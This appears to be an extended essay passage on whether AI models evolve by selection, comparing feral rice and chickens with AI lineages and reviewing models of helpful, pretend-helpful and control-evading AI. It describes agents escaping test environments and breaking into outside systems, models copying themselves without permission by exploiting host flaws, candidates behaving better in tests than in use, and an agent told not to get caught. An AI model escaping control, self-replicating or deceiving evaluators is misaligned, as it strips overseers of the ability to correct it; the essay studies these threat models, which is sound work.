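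The weeds regained the ability to shed their grain and to produce seeds that can lie dormant in the soil for years, two traits that farmers had bred out of rice. They mostly did so without undoing the original genetic changes. Qiu and colleagues looked for the parts of the genome where weeds differ most from the crop. In weeds from the *japonica* type of rice, only 2.1% of these parts overlapped with those that changed during domestication. In most weeds from the *indica* type, 7.6% did. *Something old, something new*, a study of Colombian weedy rice, reports that the weeds shed their grain although all of them still carry the crop's version of *sh4*, a gene that helps cultivated rice hold on to its grain.

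Some bred traits persisted in weeds because they help weeds too. According to *Genomic divergence during feralization reveals both conserved and distinct mechanisms*, Japanese weedy rice inherited its short stature from the crop, and being short makes it harder to spot in a paddy. Other traits are new, including a germination strategy that evolved from existing genetic variation, according to *The New Is Old*.

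### The chickens of Kauai

Polynesian settlers brought red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of domestic chickens, to Kauai around 1200. Hurricanes in 1982 and 1992 wrecked the island's coops and released large numbers of domestic birds. *Population structure and hybridisation in a population of Hawaiian feral chickens* (Martin Cerezo, López and colleagues, 2023) uses the feral birds' genomes to date the interbreeding between junglefowl and domestic chickens to about 1981, with a range of 1976 to 1995. It also reports a clear genetic contribution from White Leghorns, the breed Muir used in his cages.

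In *Feralisation targets different genomic loci to domestication in the chicken* (2016), Johnsson, Gering and colleagues sequenced 23 of the feral birds and looked for stretches of the genome with unusually little variation, a sign that selection has made one version common. Two methods agreed on 17 stretches, only 5 of which overlapped with stretches selected in domestic chickens.

One of the 17 selected stretches contains a gene whose activity was correlated with broodiness in a laboratory cross. Breeders have almost eliminated brooding from laying hens because a hen stops laying when she sits on her eggs, but a feral hen on Kauai has to sit to produce chicks. The Kauai birds have kept other domestic genes, including some at two sites where modern breeds all carry the same variant. Domestic chickens have larger combs than junglefowl, and junglefowl prefer mates with large combs, so the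 feral birds may have benefited from this domestic trait. One of the selected stretches, which seems to come from domestic birds, contains a gene associated with comb size.

These findings are less certain than those for rice. Nobody sampled the birds before the storms, and chance can also remove variation. Some of what looks like reversion may come from the junglefowl already on the island.

Feral animals do not revert on a fixed timetable. Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues (2023), in *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*, found that feral mink had regained the brain size their ancestors lost in captivity. Australian feral pigs have not regained their lost brain size in 200 years, according to *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*.

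### Feral is not wild

A feral population, unlike a wild one, has bred ancestors, and it keeps whatever bred traits selection and chance have not yet removed. For example, Lord and colleagues cite an estimate that 76 to 83% of all dogs live outside direct human control, but these dogs have not become wolves.

Free-living dogs are feral in the sense used here if people controlled their ancestors' breeding, though Lord and colleagues warn against assuming that free-living animals descend from strays. They use "feral" only for populations that no longer need a human-made environment, such as Australia's dingoes, so they count most free-living dogs as domestic.

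A reader who commented on Boudry's essay pointed out that there is no wild AI, so an escaped AI could only be feral, and it would probably keep much of the docility that people had selected for. Shortness survived in weedy rice because it helped the plants reproduce, while reluctance to brood is a handicap for the feral chickens on Kauai. These cases suggest that docility would last in a feral AI only if it did not reduce the number of copies, or if selection had not had time to remove it.

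### When helping people pays

Butler supposed in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model to find out when that would be true.

The individuals in the model are AI instances, grouped into lineages that share weights and infrastructure. A generation is one cycle of training and release. In each generation, an instance either puts all its resources into making more instances or diverts a fraction c of those resources to helping people. With probability p, a failure hits the whole lineage. An instance then has descendants only if people restore it or it can recover without them. People restore helpful instances with probability s and unhelpful ones with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately people target their help.

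Helping people therefore works like insurance. A lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal times but may lose nearly everything in a failure. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, one such loss can outweigh many good years. In the long run, selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth. If people give helpful AI nothing extra in normal times, the share of helpful instances in that lineage is

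f = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

where a is the AI's ability to recover alone, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. (A result below 0 means that no instances help, and one above 1 means that all do.)

In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, failures hit 2% of generations and helping costs 10% of an instance's resources, so p = 0.02 and c = 0.10. The formula then gives these results:

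| Accuracy of targeting (s) | AI's ability to recover alone (a) | Share that helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | None |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.21 | None |

If people's accuracy is below about 85.5%, selection favours AI that gives no help at all, even if that AI cannot recover alone. Once AI can recover about a fifth as well as people can restore it, even perfect accuracy does not make selection favour help.

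Rewards in normal times can do much more than rescue after failures. If a reward is worth a fraction B of an instance's normal output, selection favours a lineage in which every instance helps whenever

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

This has the form of Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting in place of relatedness. In the example, a reward of about 11% would be enough at 95% accuracy. Customers who pay for useful models already provide something like this reward, although GPT-4o showed that they may also reward flattery. General prosperity does not count as a reward, because unhelpful lineages benefit from it too.

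The example assumes that instances of a lineage choose independently, so some help and others don't, but copies of one model may behave much more alike. Lo and Zhao also consider the extreme case in which all instances make the same choice. Selection then favours either full help or none. With the same 2% and 10% and perfect targeting, the limit on AI's own recovery under their formula is about 0.6% of people's ability instead of 20%. Nobody has measured how often failures wipe out whole lineages, so all these figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

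Both thresholds can also become harder to meet over time. AI lineages may put resources into their own recovery, or become so numerous that people can restore only a few of them. Checking which AI deserves help takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit, so people may leave it to others. Lo and Zhao treat the willingness to check as an inherited trait that changes over human generations, but in practice governments and companies could pay for inspectors much sooner.

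### Penalties, pretence and what follows control

People can also restrict the copying of AI they judge to be unhelpful. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under such restrictions. The first ignores what people want. The second helps people, which reduces its growth by 10%. The third only appears to help, which reduces its growth by 15%. The fourth copies itself where people have no control, which reduces its growth by 20%. Evaluators misjudge the first two types 10% of the time. The table shows each type's growth rate, where 1 is the rate without any of these reductions or penalties.

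| Penalty on copying | Ignores people | Helps | Appears to help | Evades control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

A weak penalty doesn't make up for the disadvantage of helping. A very strong one also hurts helpful AI, because evaluators sometimes penalise it by mistake, while AI that has put resources into a good disguise escapes. Genuinely helpful AI outcompetes the rest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

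Better evaluation widens that range. If evaluators were wrong 5% of the time instead of 10%, helping would still be the best strategy under the maximum penalty, though narrowly. But if appearing to help took less effort than helping, no penalty would make helping the best strategy. Developers therefore need tests that are both accurate and hard to fake.

Even when control works, its effect may fade after it ends. Suppose people no longer favour helpful AI when they restore systems, and helpful AIs reproduce 5% less than unhelpful ones in each AI generation. If 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful AIs falls in that time to about 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%, of its starting value. This requires less helpful variants, so if control has removed them all, new ones have to arise first.

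The decline can also be slow. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which people continued to favour helpful AI after control ended. Over the first 50 AI generations, the average share of helpful behaviour was still at least 87%, although selection was reducing it towards long-run levels of 20 to 48%. Someone who checked the AI soon after control ended could easily conclude that its good behaviour was permanent.

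### Leaving a test environment

In 2026, AI agents left test environments and broke into outside systems. Lo and Zhao mention one such incident. Escaping alone does not make an agent feral, because it may still depend on a model running on its developer's computers and would then stop when the developer shut the model down. To found a feral population, an agent would have to copy its weights to computers where they could keep running, and the copies would have to make further copies. To evolve, that population would also have to meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, differential reproduction and heredity.

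An agent that breaks out only once meets none of these conditions. Later models could still inherit its tendency to break out if the developer trained them from the same weights, but then people would be doing the copying.

### Antibiotics and computer viruses

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that if AI did begin to evolve outside human control, imperfect attempts to contain it would select for AI that can evade them. They compare this to the way widespread use of antibiotics promotes resistance.

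Weedy rice supports the warning. Companies introduced herbicide-resistant rice in the United States in 2002 so that farmers could spray the weeds without killing the crop, and farmers reported resistant weeds by 2004 (Wedger, Roma-Burgos and Olsen, 2022, *Genomic revolution of US weedy rice*). The researchers collected 48 weedy rice plants from five Arkansas fields in 2018, and 46 had at least some resistance.

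Most of the resistant weeds had acquired the gene by interbreeding with the resistant crop, so the control programme had supplied the resistance as well as the selection for it. A first cross gets half its genome from each parent, but the descendants' genomes were on average about 70 to 74% weed. They had kept the resistance gene while losing many of the crop's other genes. A feral AI might similarly pick up tools that people had built to defend against it, without picking up the restraint of the models that normally use them.

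But Müller and colleagues overstate their case when they write that an imperfect measure is "bound to" undermine itself. Smallpox, which Boudry mentions as a rare success, disappeared even though vaccinators never reached everyone. Resistance spreads only if some variants are resistant and reproduce faster than people can remove them.

Boudry expects a long arms race instead, and points to computer viruses. A new virus may have an advantage at first, but defenders adapt, and decades of this contest have produced no truly catastrophic outcome. He thinks well-aligned AI would help hunt down feral AI.

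The comparison with computer viruses is weaker than it looks because viruses hardly evolve by themselves. Programmers write the new ones, and viruses that alter their own code mostly do so to avoid detection. Defenders have been able to keep up with human programmers so far, but a capable AI could search for new weaknesses on its own. However, it would need far more memory and computing power than a virus, so it could hide on fewer computers.

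Boudry also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Lo and Zhao's model supports this for AI that cannot recover without people. As the human population shrinks, each failure destroys more of the AI, and people recover. But if AI can recover and grow fast enough alone, people in the model can die out while the AI continues to spread.

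## When selection by people counts as evolution of the models

The table compares the five cases from breeding with the five from AI and technology.

| Case | What reproduces | Who selects | Criterion | What is inherited | Could it persist without people? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pigeons and sheep | Animals | Fanciers and farmers | A show standard, or the owner's preference | Genes | Some breeds could |
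| Cereals | Plants | Farmers, mostly without meaning to | Grain still on the ear at harvest | Genes | No, because tough ears can't sow themselves |
| Laying hens | Hens and cockerels, chosen by family | Muir | Results of the whole cage | Genes | Doubtful, because they rarely sit on eggs |
| Foxes | Foxes | Belyaev and Trut's team | Tameness | Genes | Unknown |
| Feral rice and chickens | Plants and birds | Nobody, though farmers kill some weeds | Survival and reproduction | Genes, some of them from breeding | The chickens could; the rice depends on paddies |
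| Claude | Model versions | Anthropic | A written standard, test results, safety and cost | Recipes and data, perhaps weights | No |
| GPT-4o | Model versions | OpenAI, guided partly by users | Test results and users' approval | Weights between updates, and some of its style afterwards | No |
| Transformer designs | Parts of recipes | Researchers and companies | Performance and cost | Formulas and code | No |
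| Open-weight models | Weights | Thousands of developers | Usefulness, price and convenience | Altered weights | No |
| Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine | Programs; agents' code | Nobody in Tierra; a formula that people set in the other | Fast copying; coding scores | Program code | Only while the computers run |

The inheritance column has the same entry for all the animals and plants, but several different entries for AI. Who does the selecting divides the cases less neatly. Nobody picked the parents of Kauai's chickens or of the programs in Tierra, and both sheep breeders and ChatGPT's users produced results they hadn't planned.

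The two halves of the table also differ in where the changes come from. AI developers make most changes through training, so a series of better models does not by itself show that models evolve.

### Whether selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, with no motivation to cooperate with people.

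In one of his examples, a careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it does better whenever an undetected crime would be profitable. Companies that keep the stricter rule then lose business.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but object that "natural selection" changes its meaning between the two premises. It has Lewontin's minimal sense, which covers breeding, in the first premise, but means blind selection in the second, because the evidence for selfishness comes from animals that nobody bred. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether a population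 evolves, but it greatly affects which traits result. Selection has made most dogs less aggressive because owners kill or refuse to breed from dogs that attack people, though some breeders wanted fierce dogs and produced them.

The objection is correct, and it defeats the general argument, because Lewontin's conditions alone do not predict selfishness. But it does not refute the example of the two companies, where people do the choosing and some of them prefer the agent that breaks the law when that is profitable.

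People can also select by a criterion that looks sensible and get something useless. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another charged 1 unit per output token, so an agent that used fewer than 100 tokens made a profit.

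When an agent went bankrupt, the system replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The researchers did not tell the agents, or the model that rewrote the prompts, how payment worked. They also ran a neutral condition with no payments, in which the system removed two agents at random each round and picked the parents at random. The table gives averages from ten runs of each condition.

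| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per problem, first and last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% and 94% | 312 and 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% and 10% | 309 and 160 |
| Neutral | 38% and 67% | 310 and 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, prompts came to include phrases such as "You are a silent calculator", and agents that skipped the working got the answer wrong. Accuracy fell as a correlated response to selection for brevity. Across all agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82.

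Pilgrim and colleagues think these cheap, useless agents resemble the selfish ones that Hendrycks predicts. The resemblance is loose, since the agents had no aims of their own, and customers who checked the answers would stop paying. The result is more relevant to work that customers can't or don't check. It also partly supports both sides of the argument. People set the payment rule that determined which agents spread, as Boudry and Friederich would expect, but nobody had wanted an agent that was wrong nine times out of ten.

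Boudry and Friederich also consider the objection that an AI could understand how people select it and hide its selfishness. They reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, which makes the objection nearly circular. A Darwinian version of the objection would need each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last, without provoking developers to select against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

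The charge of circularity is fair if the question is how selfishness first arises. But a trace of it could come from training on human writing or from badly chosen rewards, and selection could then increase it. Developers who select only against visible selfishness could favour models whose selfishness is harder to see, just as rice farmers' weeding favoured barnyard grass that looked like rice.

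### Cows, chess computers and control

Müller and colleagues doubt that domestication offers much reassurance. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they argue that people select livestock and crops for traits that have little to do with control, such as fur colour, the taste of milk or the size of a corn stalk. But people select AI for cognitive capacity, they say, "closing the very gap that enables human control".

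Breeding cows to give more milk does not make them better at opening gates, but selecting AI agents for skill at finding software flaws may make them better at getting out of their test environments. However, people have also bred animals for tameness, which affects control more directly than almost any other trait, and AI developers likewise try to select for obedience as well as ability. Their control over more capable models depends on whether they can increase both together.

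Boudry answers with the example of chess computers. For decades, people have selected them for greater ability, and they now play far better than any grandmaster without having become harder to control. He argues that a desire for dominance or self-preservation arises only if someone programs it or thousands of generations of blind selection produce it, and that intelligence alone does not bring it about.

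The chess example shows that a system can gain ability without gaining a wish to dominate. It is weak evidence about AI agents, though. A chess program can only choose moves, so greater skill gives it no new way to affect anything outside the game, whereas an agent that writes and runs programs gains such ways as it improves. Even in chess, the strongest players can no longer judge many of the computer's moves without another computer's help. This is harmless in a game, but people who supervise an agent need to be able to judge what it does.

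Boudry's reply also concerns a system's inclinations, while the objection concerns its abilities. Claude Mythos Preview is a better test than a chess program because Anthropic measured both. It could break into major operating systems, yet by nearly all measures it was the company's best-aligned model so far. This supports Boudry, though it is only one model. But a more able model could still do more damage if it failed in a rare case or if a malicious user got hold of it.

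### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed these arguments in a letter published in July 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had also published *Evolvable AI*. He called the assessment of how close AI was to a dangerous Darwinian regime "overstated". Müller and colleagues replied that regulators should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because the possible harm includes the collapse of society. They cited the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

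Boudry objects that this principle ignores the benefits people give up. He blames it for opposition to Golden Rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, and for opposition to nuclear power that led to more deaths from air pollution. He allows for a narrower rule against catastrophic and irreversible risks.

Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents, so their disagreement hardly matters there. It matters more for measures with serious drawbacks. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *Evolvable AI* calls for central human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete". Taken literally, that would rule out publishing weights, and thousands of developers would lose their starting material. Planning for the worst outcome does not show whether the added safety would justify that loss.

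The reply also claims, without offering evidence, that there is a trade-off between how useful an AI system is and how well people can control it. This is plausible for autonomy, since an agent that asks permission at every step is slower than one that doesn't. It is less plausible for honesty, which makes an agent both more useful and easier to supervise.

Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether it comes from evolution or from training, gives AI systems leverage over people, which they could use to gain further abilities, including self-replication. Boudry answers that apparent deception in language models is only imitation of deceptive people. True deception, he argues, requires something that can benefit from it. A moth doesn't understand its deceptive markings, but the genes for them become more common when the markings work. Once a language model is in use, he says, its future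 copying doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

This is mostly right for a model already in use, although users' ratings can influence the next version, but it is wrong for a candidate that a company is still testing. If a candidate behaves better in tests than it will in use, the company may make millions of copies of it and train successors from its weights. If this happened over several generations, it would be the same kind of feedback that Boudry accepts for the moth.

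Boudry also distinguishes two meanings of "goal". Evolved animals have lasting drives that they can't give up, while digital systems have narrow targets set by people and "just sit there" without a request. One reader replied under the essay that agents now pursue goals for about an hour, and that the length of the tasks they can do doubles roughly every seven months. Another pointed to the OpenAI agents that left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident fits Boudry's view that AI has not evolved selfish drives, but it also means that AI can be dangerous without them, since these agents needed only a task and the ability to keep working on it.

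The most important new evidence that Müller and colleagues cite in their PNAS reply comes from two experiments on self-replication. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit instruction. In the other, language models copied themselves without permission by exploiting flaws in the host computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but it removes an obstacle to an ecosystem scenario. These results, which Boudry's essay does not discuss, weaken his case that such a scenario is distant, because that case depends on people controlling how models are copied. The experiments do not show that any line of models has spread for many generations despite people's efforts to stop it.

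The two sides also argued about a comparison with Covid-19. Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", and Boudry objected that the virus, unlike any AI, had a very long history of evolution in wild animals. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant only that people knew how such diseases reach humans and could have regulated the routes. On that reading, the comparison supports regulation but is no longer evidence of how far AI has evolved.

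### How Darwinian a population of models is

Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. In paradigm cases, such as most animal populations, selection can build complex adaptations. Marginal cases meet Lewontin's conditions only partly or weakly. Boudry and Friederich give as examples slime moulds, empires that grow without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves without mutating.

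One of Godfrey-Smith's dimensions is the accuracy of inheritance, which should be high but not perfect. Complex cells make at most about one lasting error per ten billion DNA letters copied. Copies of a weights file are normally perfect, so copying alone leaves no variation to select from. Variation has to come from retraining, which changes many weights at once in a direction the developer has chosen.

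Another dimension is how much an individual's success depends on its own characteristics. Much of GPT-4o's use came from being ChatGPT's default model, much as a plant may thrive because it landed on good soil rather than because it has better roots. Selection also works best when small changes in an individual have small effects on its success. Fine-tuning often meets this condition, but training on 6,000 examples of insecure code made one model hostile on unrelated subjects.

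AI models come closer to the paradigm in having some parts that reproduce and others that don't. Only a hen's egg cells can contribute genes to the next generation, while her muscles and feathers help her survive. Similarly, a model's stored weights can give rise to a successor, while its millions of running instances do the work and leave no offspring.

Models also need outside machinery to reproduce, but this does not rule out their evolving. Godfrey-Smith calls things of this kind scaffolded reproducers. His examples include viruses, which infected cells copy, and chromosomes, which a cell copies when it divides. Viruses evolve very well despite relying on cells. The need for machinery matters less than whether anyone can stop the copying. An engineer can test a model and refuse to copy it, whereas an infected cell copies a virus without testing it.

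By these measures, the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine and the longer chains of open-weight fine-tunes are moderately good Darwinian populations, although people or AI models direct many of the changes. A single company's line of models is a poor one because it has few members and its changes are large and planned. Transformer designs are even poorer if we count the models as the population, because a new model can take features from many unrelated ones.

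A rival definition of evolution does not require reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* defines Darwinian evolution as a change in the distribution of variation over time, caused by interactions with the environment that affect fitness. The paper supports this definition with simulations, partly to explain how life could have begun before anything reproduced. By this definition, a population of models could evolve when users abandon one model for another, even if neither has a successor. The definition may suit the origin of life, but for AI it does not distinguish between choosing among finished models and building new ones from the best.

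Regulators also have to decide which population to examine. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers both the model and the agent system around it. The simulated markets support this, because an inspector who examined only Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have found the same weights in every round while the prompts around it evolved and accuracy fell to 10%.

### Separating selection from retraining

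Price's equation, which separated the drift in open-weight licences from selection, can also show whether selection changed a line of models. It requires each parent model's score, its number of successors and their scores. Suppose a company scores four models for caution on a scale from 0 to 1, and retraining makes every successor 0.3 less cautious than its parent.

| Parent's score | Number of successors | Score of each successor |
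| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0 | None |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | None |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.5 |

The parents average 0.5 and have one successor each on average, so w̄ = 1. The selection term is the covariance between successors and scores:

Cov(w, z)/w̄ = (0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8)/4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2

The transmission term is the average change from parent to successor, counted once for every successor:

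E(w × Δz)/w̄ = 4 × (−0.3)/4 = −0.3

The total is −0.1, and the successors do average (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.4. The company had favoured cautious models, but retraining more than cancelled the effect. Someone who saw only the two averages might wrongly conclude that the company had been selecting reckless models. Changing the retraining would help more than stricter selection.

If the company had handed out the same numbers of successors at random, the selection term would have been at least this large one time in six, so it does not show that caution caused a model to have more successors. A company with only a few models per generation can't easily tell selection from luck, which is another reason a short line of versions makes a poor Darwinian population.

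A neutral condition such as the one Pilgrim and colleagues used helps with both problems. In that condition, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% without any selection, apparently because rewritten prompts tended to encourage more detailed working, though the rise was not statistically significant. Rewriting might therefore account for up to 29 of the 57 points gained in the market with fines. The true share is probably smaller, because that market replaced fewer than one agent per round while the neutral condition replaced two, so the market's prompts were rewritten fewer times. In the market that charged for tokens, selection worked against the effect of rewriting and left accuracy 57 points below the neutral level.

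Family trees confirmed that some prompts had reproduced much more than others. All the final agents descended from a single founder in eight of the ten runs with token charges, but in none of the neutral runs.

Lo and Zhao make a similar distinction in their model of adaptation, where the average can change because better-adapted lineages grow or because the others learn. By their formulas, learning moves the average about 6,000 times as far as selection does in the first generation of the example where one individual in 10,000 starts with the best behaviour.

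AI companies probably resemble this example more than a flock of hens, because they train every model heavily and choose among only a few. If so, most of the change in their models' behaviour belongs in the transmission term, and "evolution by selection" describes only a small part of it. The companies could check this, because they have the scores of the versions they rejected.

### If the selectors wanted something else

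A population can evolve by selection whether or not anyone directs it. We can judge how far people's purposes direct the selection by asking what would happen if those purposes changed. When poultry judges decided that the Spanish cock's comb should stand upright, breeders produced upright combs within five years. In early wheat, by contrast, tough ears would have spread even if farmers had disliked them, as long as the farmers reaped ripe fields and sowed the grain on new ground.

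In most of the AI cases, a change of purpose would matter a lot. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of deciding that it had given users' approval too much weight. If Zhang and colleagues had chosen different tests, the Darwin Gödel Machine would have built on different agents. In the simulated markets, accuracy was 10% under one payment rule and 94% under another. Tierra is the exception, because Ray's opinion of parasites had no effect on them unless he changed the rules of the system.

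The answer can depend on how many selectors change their minds. If one company stopped rewarding its agents for speed while customers still wanted fast ones, rivals' agents would replace its own. Hendrycks expects companies and countries that resist such pressures to lose influence, and this is the strongest part of his argument. Boudry and Friederich also accept that competition can produce results no competitor intended. But if all companies changed at once, perhaps because a law required it, the result would change too. Kauai's chickens would keep evolving as before whatever people decided, unless people caught or killed them. Competition among AI companies is therefore not blind selection, but a single company may have little more influence over it than a single medieval farmer had over rye.

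These tests can give different results for the same system. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents evolve by selection, but people's purposes still direct them. Anthropic's purposes clearly direct Claude, but outsiders can't tell whether its versions evolve by selection, because they don't have its pedigree or the rejected candidates' scores.

### Models, recipes, companies or people with AI

Competition between AI companies may cause something other than the models to evolve. Boudry quotes the American engineer Eric Drexler, who wrote that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that face pressure to survive. Architectures and training procedures are part of the recipe for making a model. Nelson and Winter would look instead at companies and their routines.

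In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026) adds a less familiar candidate, a combination of people and AI that reproduces as a unit. Complex cells began with such a merger, when one ancient microbe came to live with another, and their descendants can no longer reproduce apart. Rainey asks whether something people made, rather than an independent partner, could become part of such a unit.

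He describes current AI as "persistence without descent", meaning that developers retrain and update a system, which keeps its improvements but has no offspring. The description fits a service such as ChatGPT, which keeps its name while the model behind it changes. It fits open-weight models less well, because one parent can have thousands of recorded children at the same time.

Rainey describes three ways in which AI could become involved in human evolution:

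- AI systems that do not reproduce could change which people have children, for instance if institutions made having children depend on using a particular system. Only the people would reproduce.
- AI lineages that copy themselves could form partnerships with people, as separate species do.
- Children could inherit AI systems derived from the ones their parents used, along with the information those systems had accumulated. The family and its AI would then reproduce together.

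The last of these has a timing problem. Claude versions have lasted about 14 months, so a human generation of 25 years would span roughly 20 of them. Parents could pass on their data and settings, but probably not the model they grew up with.

Companies could form such combinations much sooner. Rainey points out that businesses vary and compete but do not usually reproduce. If a company stored its routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new place and hire people there to work with it. Competition would then favour the combinations that most reliably produced others like themselves, and these would tend to keep employees who followed the AI's routines. He warns that people could end up like mitochondria. Mitochondria descend from one of those ancient microbes and supply the cell with energy, but they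 have lost most of their genes and much of their independence.

This is speculation, as Rainey says of his whole analysis of humans and AI. Franchise chains already partly fit, since each new restaurant copies an operating manual, but people still write the manual and can ignore it. A stronger sign would be branches that kept their parent company's peculiar habits after all the original staff had left and founded further branches with the same habits.

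Each answer to what evolves leads to different expectations.

| What evolves | What should happen if this answer is right |
| --- | --- |
| Models | Faults that nobody tested for run in families of weights and disappear when a company starts again from random ones |
| Recipes | Models from unrelated companies become alike as methods spread, and a fault returns whenever someone reuses the data or rewards that caused it |
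| Companies | A company's models keep a recognisable character through changes of weights and design, and lose it when its ways of working change |
| People with AI | New organisations resemble the ones their AI systems came from, and people who do not fit the systems' routines leave or lose their jobs |

Different traits can pass from one model to the next through different channels, such as the weights or the training data. A developer could trace a particular habit, such as a fondness for jargon, by changing one channel at a time. It could train one small model from the old weights with new data, and another from random weights with the old data. If only the first had the habit, the weights had carried it, and selection among models could have made it more common. If only the second had it, the habit came from the data, and retiring every model with the habit would not stop it from returning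 in the next model trained on that data.
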